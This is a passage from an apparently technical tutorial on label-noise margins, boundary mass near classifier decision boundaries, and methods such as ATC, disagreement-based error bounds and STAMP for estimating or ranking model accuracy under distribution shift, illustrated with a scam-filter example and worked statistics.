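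### Why one label per input does not reveal the noise margin

The noise margin depends on η(x), but most datasets have only one label for each input. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 parcel notices, all worded differently, are scams. Every notice might have η = 0.6, or the exact wording might determine the label, making η either 0 or 1 for each notice. If nothing limits how η varies between texts, the labels fit both explanations equally well. But the share of notices with a noise margin of at most 0.1 is 100% under the first explanation and 0% under the second.

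One remedy is to collect several labels per input. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) considers datasets that pair each input with the distribution of labels from human annotators. With m independent labels for an input near η = 1/2, the standard error of the estimated η is about 0.5/√m. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 labels per input, and 0.01 takes 2,500. Annotators may also share a mistake. If they all call a courier's notice a scam, their agreement does not establish how often such notices are scams.

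The alternative is to make an assumption about η. If η is smooth, one can average the labels of nearby inputs, as the learners in the previous section do. One can also use a calibrated model's predicted probability as η, but only if η is nearly the same for all inputs with the same predicted probability. Calibration alone ensures only that, for example, 70% of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 have label 1. Half of those inputs could have η = 0.5 and the other half η = 0.9. The noise margin computed from the predicted probability would then be 0.2 for all of them, although the true margin is 0 for half.

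One can test a noise condition under strong assumptions about the inputs. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm for doing so, which covers normally distributed inputs, linear classifiers and a version of Massart's condition. Data that satisfy these assumptions must pass the test, and whenever data pass, the learner outputs a classifier certified to be close to optimal. Other data may pass too, so the test certifies the classifier but does not measure the noise margins. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies the same problem for linear boundaries that need not pass through the centre of the distribution.

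### Counting inputs near the boundary

For the score margin or the distance margin, the procedure is simple:

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in training. Training usually pushes the scores of its own examples away from zero, so counting those would underestimate the boundary mass.
2. Count the inputs with a margin of at most t, and divide by the sample size.
3. Repeat for several values of t.
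4. Plot the shares against t with both axes logarithmic. If the boundary mass is C·t^α, its logarithm is log C + α·log t, so the points lie on a line with slope α.

Suppose that a sample of 1,000 inputs gives these counts:

| t | Inputs with margin at most t | Share | Standard error relative to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 2.6% | 19% |
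| 0.4 | 50 | 5.0% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 97 | 9.7% | 10% |

For the strip with t = 0.1, the standard error is √(0.012 × 0.988/1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of sampled points in the strip, so it grows as the strip narrows and contains fewer points.

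The slope between the two widest strips is ln(97/50)/ln 2 = 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.14. Between the two narrowest strips it is 1.26, with a standard error of about 0.5, which is compatible with anything from α = 1/2 to α = 2. Each strip contains the narrower ones, so the points are not independent, and ordinary regression software usually reports too small an error for the slope. Estimating α with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 inputs in the strip, or a sample of more than 8,000 if the strip holds 1.2% of inputs.

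Wide strips around the decision boundary contain more inputs, but they can give a misleading estimate of the exponent, which describes how the mass within t of the boundary behaves as t approaches zero. The mass at small t also matters for accuracy, because a score change of 0.01 can flip only inputs with margins of at most 0.01. Suppose that 99% of inputs follow a distribution in which the mass within t is t³, while the margins of the other 1% are uniform between 0 and 1. The total mass is then 0.99·t³ + 0.01·t. On a log-log plot, its slope is 2.9 around t = 0.5 but close to 1 at t = 0.01. Extending the line from t = 0.5 down to t = 0.01 gives a mass about 70 times too small. A sample of 1,000 would probably not reveal this error, because it would contain, on average, only 0.1 inputs with margins of at most 0.01.

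Even if none of 1,000 sampled inputs falls within t of the boundary, the true share could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the sample alone does not prove that the distribution has a gap there.

Bounding the flip rate often doesn't require the exponent α. If compression changes every score by at most 0.1, the flip rate is at most the fraction of examples whose scores are within t = 0.1 of the decision threshold. The upper end of that fraction's confidence interval accounts for sampling error. A fitted C and α are useful mainly for values of t where the sample has too few examples to estimate the fraction directly, but departures from the fitted line are also hardest to detect there.

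### Why the exponent is usually 1

Suppose the signed score f(X) has a continuous probability density that is positive at zero. For small t, the probability that the score lies between −t and t is about 2t times the density at zero, so α = 1 and C is about twice that density. For standard normal scores, the density at zero is 0.40, which gives C = 0.80, as in the earlier example.

An exponent other than 1 requires the density to vanish or become infinite at zero, as it would if training left a gap in the scores at the boundary or concentrated many of them there. Two ordinary models will therefore often have the same exponent and differ only in the coefficient C. If 1.2% of inputs lie within 0.1 of one model's boundary and 3% lie within 0.1 of another's, then C is about 0.12 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A small movement of the inputs can flip up to 2.5 times as many predictions in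 the second model as in the first.

The same holds for distances from a smooth boundary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, prove that

P(distance from X to the boundary ≤ t) = μ·t + a remainder of order t²,

where μ is twice the integral of the input density over the boundary. The factor of two accounts for the two sides. The theorem assumes a bounded boundary without corners and a smooth density near it.

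### Boundary mass and the number of labels a learner needs

Zhang and colleagues use this coefficient to compare representations. A pretrained network with fixed weights turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a linear classifier then learns a new task from a few labelled examples. Several pretrained networks may look equally suitable. The paper asks which of them will need the fewest labels, and proposes the measure

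ψ = μ / (share of inputs in the smaller predicted class).

Because of its denominator, ψ can rise while the boundary mass falls. With standard normal features, moving the boundary from b = 0 to b = 1 puts it in a sparser region, so μ falls from 0.80 to 0.48. But the smaller class also shrinks from 50% to 16% of inputs, so ψ rises from 1.6 to 3.1. Limits on the flip rate depend on μ rather than ψ.

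To estimate ψ, one trains the linear classifier on one part of the data and computes the distances of independent inputs from its boundary. The estimate is the share of these inputs within a chosen distance t of the boundary, divided by t and by the share of inputs in the smaller class. If 12 of 1,000 inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary and 40% of the inputs belong to the smaller class, the estimate is 0.012/(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.3. The estimate is noisy when t is small and biased by the term of order t² when t is large. For their main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues chose t so that about a fifth of all inputs usually lie within it. With this choice, estimates from random halves of the data ranked the classifiers almost identically.

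**Stretching across the boundary.** Suppose that a smooth, invertible map T transforms the features and that the boundary moves with them. If T doubles all distances across the boundary, the inputs now within 0.2 of it are those that used to be within 0.1, so μ halves. If T doubles distances along the boundary instead, the density of inputs halves, but the boundary becomes twice as large, and the two effects cancel. In general the new coefficient is

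2 ∫ p(x) · ‖DT(x)^(−⊤) n(x)‖ dA(x),

where the integral runs over the old boundary, p is the old density, n(x) is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and DT(x)^(−⊤) is the inverse transpose of the matrix of derivatives of T. For a stretch by a factor s straight across the boundary, the term inside the bars has length 1/s. To first order, stretching along the boundary has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 74 maps of artificial two-dimensional data, including rotations, shears and uneven stretches. The median relative error between predicted and measured mass was 0.38%. The formula is a theorem, so this small error mostly shows that the counting estimator works when the density and the boundary are known.

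Another experiment stretched real image features from two pretrained networks, on eight tasks each. The label budget here was the number of labels per class needed to reach 90% of the best accuracy obtained with all the data. Stretching the features by a factor of two across the boundary lowered the average budget from 3.62 to 2.08 labels per class, while the same stretch along the boundary changed it by only 0.02. But the direction of the stretch came from a classifier trained on all the labels, so the stretched features contained information about the correct labels that a learner with few labels would not have.

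**Correlations with label budgets.** A more realistic experiment used 40 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with four pretrained networks. Each learner started with two labels per class, and Zhang and colleagues measured the mass near its first boundary. The learner then acquired more labels in one of three ways. The rank correlation between the initial measurement and the eventual label budget, where 1 means the same order, was high in all three cases:

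| How the learner chose further examples | Average budget, labels per class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| At random within each class | 7.05 | 0.779 |
| Where the current classifier was least certain | 5.57 | 0.830 |
| An equal mixture of the two | 5.47 | 0.824 |

In another experiment, where the boundary came from a classifier trained on many more labels, boundary mass had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the label budget. Accuracy on held-out data correlated more strongly with the budget, at −0.46. Adding boundary mass to all the other diagnostics raised the share of variance explained from 73.4% to 74.9%. Boundary mass thus adds a little to standard measurements, which fits the paper's proposal to use it for choosing between networks that otherwise look equally good.

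These experiments measure how many labels a learner needs. In each task the learner trains on labels from the distribution it is later tested on, so the results do not show that a fixed classifier with less boundary mass stays more accurate under distribution shift. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced boundary mass with almost no effect on accuracy. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty on inputs near the boundary, which lowered the measured ψ by 16% to 36%. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by at most 0.17 percentage points.

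### Why comparisons need a common scale

Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction, but it makes every score margin 10 times as large. Because |10·f(x)| ≤ t exactly when |f(x)| ≤ t/10, the bound C·t^α turns into

C·10^(−α)·t^α.

When α = 1, multiplying the scores by 10 reduces the coefficient from 2 to 0.2, but the classifier is the same and no more stable. A disturbance that used to change scores by 0.05 now changes them by 0.5, so the bound on the flip rate is still 10%.

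Comparing coefficients therefore requires measuring margins relative to the changes the model will encounter. One can divide each score by the model's Lipschitz constant, or by the typical score change caused by compression, as in the earlier measurements of reward models. One can also compare distances from the boundary if both models receive the same inputs in the same units.

Distances between features aren't automatically comparable between networks. If a network stretches its features by a factor of two across the boundary, μ halves, but a given change to the image also moves the features twice as far. Zhang and colleagues ranked 160 combinations of task and network by boundary mass and found that the ranking depended considerably on how the features were prepared. The ranking for features standardised to the same spread had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the ranking for raw features,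 and 0.23 with the ranking for features transformed to be uncorrelated with equal variance. When they kept the standardised features but used one fixed strip width for all networks, the correlation with the original standardised ranking was 0.67, because typical distances differed between the classifiers.

Multiplying scores by a constant does not change the exponent, but other transformations can. Replacing f by f³ preserves every sign, and so every prediction, but |f³| ≤ t means |f| ≤ t^(1/3), so the exponent falls from α to α/3. If scores are converted to probabilities with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the distance of the probability from 1/2 is about |f|/4 near the boundary, so α stays the same and C grows by a factor of 4^α for small t.

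The noise margin avoids this problem because label probabilities have a fixed scale. Its constants are comparable between problems, if anyone can estimate them.

### Predicting target accuracy from confidence

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on the target from its scores on unlabelled target inputs. The simplest averages the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target, but it depends on the scale of the scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) tested it on natural shifts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found an average error of 18.1 points. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on source data, reduced the error to 6.0 points without changing the model's predictions.

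Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source inputs below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. With two classes, confidence depends only on the score margin |f(x)|, so ATC measures the mass near the decision boundary. For example, if a filter has a source error of 6% and 6% of source messages have a margin below 0.8, ATC estimates the target error as the share of target messages with a margin below 0.8. Rescaling all the scores also rescales the threshold, so with two classes it doesn't change the estimate.

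ATC requires only that the share of inputs it counts still equal the share the model gets wrong after the shift, even if they are not the same inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that every method needs such assumptions. Even with complete knowledge of the source and of the target's input frequencies, one can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions determine the target's label probabilities.

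The earlier filter that passes prize notifications was right 92% of the time after the odds of a scam tripled. That shift raised the probability that a prize notification is a scam from 0.4 to 2/3. A covariate shift could produce the same mixture of messages but leave that probability at 0.4, and the filter would then be right 95.2% of the time. The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, so no estimate based on them can be correct for both.

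ATC nevertheless did well on many benchmarks. The table gives average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling, for the version of ATC that measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes to ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Other collections of handwritten or printed digits | 14.8 | 3.5 |
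| Living things, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, subtypes absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The largest errors occurred where the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes. The filter that confidently passes fake job offers is an extreme case. Suppose that its score margins vary slightly around 6 and that job offers have the same range of margins as other messages. ATC sets its threshold so that 1% of source messages fall below it, matching the 1% source error. About 1% of target messages also fall below it, so ATC estimates 99% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 50%. Average confidence gives an estimate of about 99.8%, the probability that corresponds to a score of 6. Both methods overestimate accuracy here because they depend on errors having low confidence.

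Errors observed in practice tend to go in the same direction. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared methods for estimating target accuracy on 11 image datasets. Confidence-based methods usually overestimated it, and the overestimate grew as the true accuracy fell.

Rosenfeld and Garg propose an upper bound on the error instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

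target error ≤ source error + disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source.

The bound holds if the true labels do not produce a larger difference in disagreement than the critic does. The critic is linear in either the model's features or its logits. Using the features gives the critic more freedom, which makes the bound safer but looser.

| Method | Shifts where it did not overestimate accuracy | Average error, in points |
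|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 |
| Critic using logits | 99% | 14.9 |
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 |

These figures exclude models trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Such training makes it hard for a critic to disagree with the model on the target alone. For those models, the bound with logits held for only 75% of shifts.

This method can still work when the filter makes confident errors. A critic that reverses the filter's label on job offers disagrees with it on 50% of target messages and 1% of source messages. The bound on the target error is then 1% + 50% − 1% = 50%, which equals the true error. If the filter labeled job offers correctly, the bound would be 49% even though the true error would be zero. The critic can detect that the target contains many messages for which the source provides little evidence, but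 not whether the filter labels them correctly. The critic must also be able to separate job offers from other messages using its features.

Other methods rely on different assumptions instead of confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses optimal transport to compare a detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training data. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. The method presumably works less well if the true class frequencies have changed since training.

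### Ranking models without target data

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to predict which models will do best on a target before any target data exist. Their score compares a model's output probabilities on two kinds of source pairs. Related pairs are images of the same class or X-rays of the same patient, and random pairs are images of different classes or patients. The score is

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference on related pairs) / (average squared difference on random pairs).

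For one of their networks, the two averages were 0.0050 and 0.0224, which gives a score of 0.78. A high score means the outputs vary mainly with the class or patient. STAMP ranks models but does not count margins or estimate any model's accuracy.

The theory assumes that η does not change, the inputs move a limited distance, and the model's outputs are Lipschitz. It also assumes that target error rises with the spread of outputs within a class and falls with the gap between classes, which is already close to the conclusion. The resulting approximate bound on target error has a leading term of 4(1 − S)/S, where S is the score. Even for the highest-scoring X-ray model, with S = 0.805, this term is 97%, so the evidence for STAMP comes from its experiments.

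Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 models on chest X-rays from one American source and compared the ranking with the models' AUROC, averaged over diseases, on four other collections. The rank correlations were 0.84 to 0.86 on three of the collections and 0.31 on the fourth, which has labels only for pneumonia. Using only the models' pneumonia outputs raised that correlation to 0.66. For 27 ImageNet models and five kinds of shift, the correlations between the score and accuracy were 0.91 to 0.98.

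Ordinary testing on labelled source data did about as well as STAMP. Over the four X-ray collections, source AUROC had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with target AUROC, against 0.72 for STAMP. STAMP did add some information, since it still correlated with results on one collection at 0.55 after adjustment for source AUROC. The average for ATC was 0.38, but that comparison is uneven because ATC estimates one model's accuracy and was not designed to rank models by AUROC. The paper also reports conflicting figures for the correlation between STAMP and a model's deviation from the general trend on one collection, giving 0.41 in one place and 0.70 in another.

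The largest misrankings, by about 20 places, had two causes. One network gave stable outputs for repeated X-rays of the source's patients but was not as stable on the target. Two others gave such extreme probabilities that their scores were almost the same as those of better models.

STAMP can also miss confident errors. Suppose the related pairs are messages from the same sender, and each sender sends only one kind of message. A filter that passes every fake job offer gives both offers in a pair the same wrong output, so the pair does not lower its score. A filter that flags every job offer gets the same score from these pairs, though the two filters have accuracies of 50% and 100% on the earlier target. Pairs chosen by true class would reveal some of the difference, but only if the source contains labelled job offers.

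Some shifts cannot be detected from the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random corruption changes the labels but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so every margin count and confidence score is the same before and after the shift. According to the paper, a separate model that audits the classifier then only has to learn one number, the share of predictions that are still correct, which takes much less target data than retraining. For the filter that passes job offers, 100 labelled target messages would give an accuracy estimate of about 50% with a standard error of 5 points, enough to rule out the 99% that ATC predicts.
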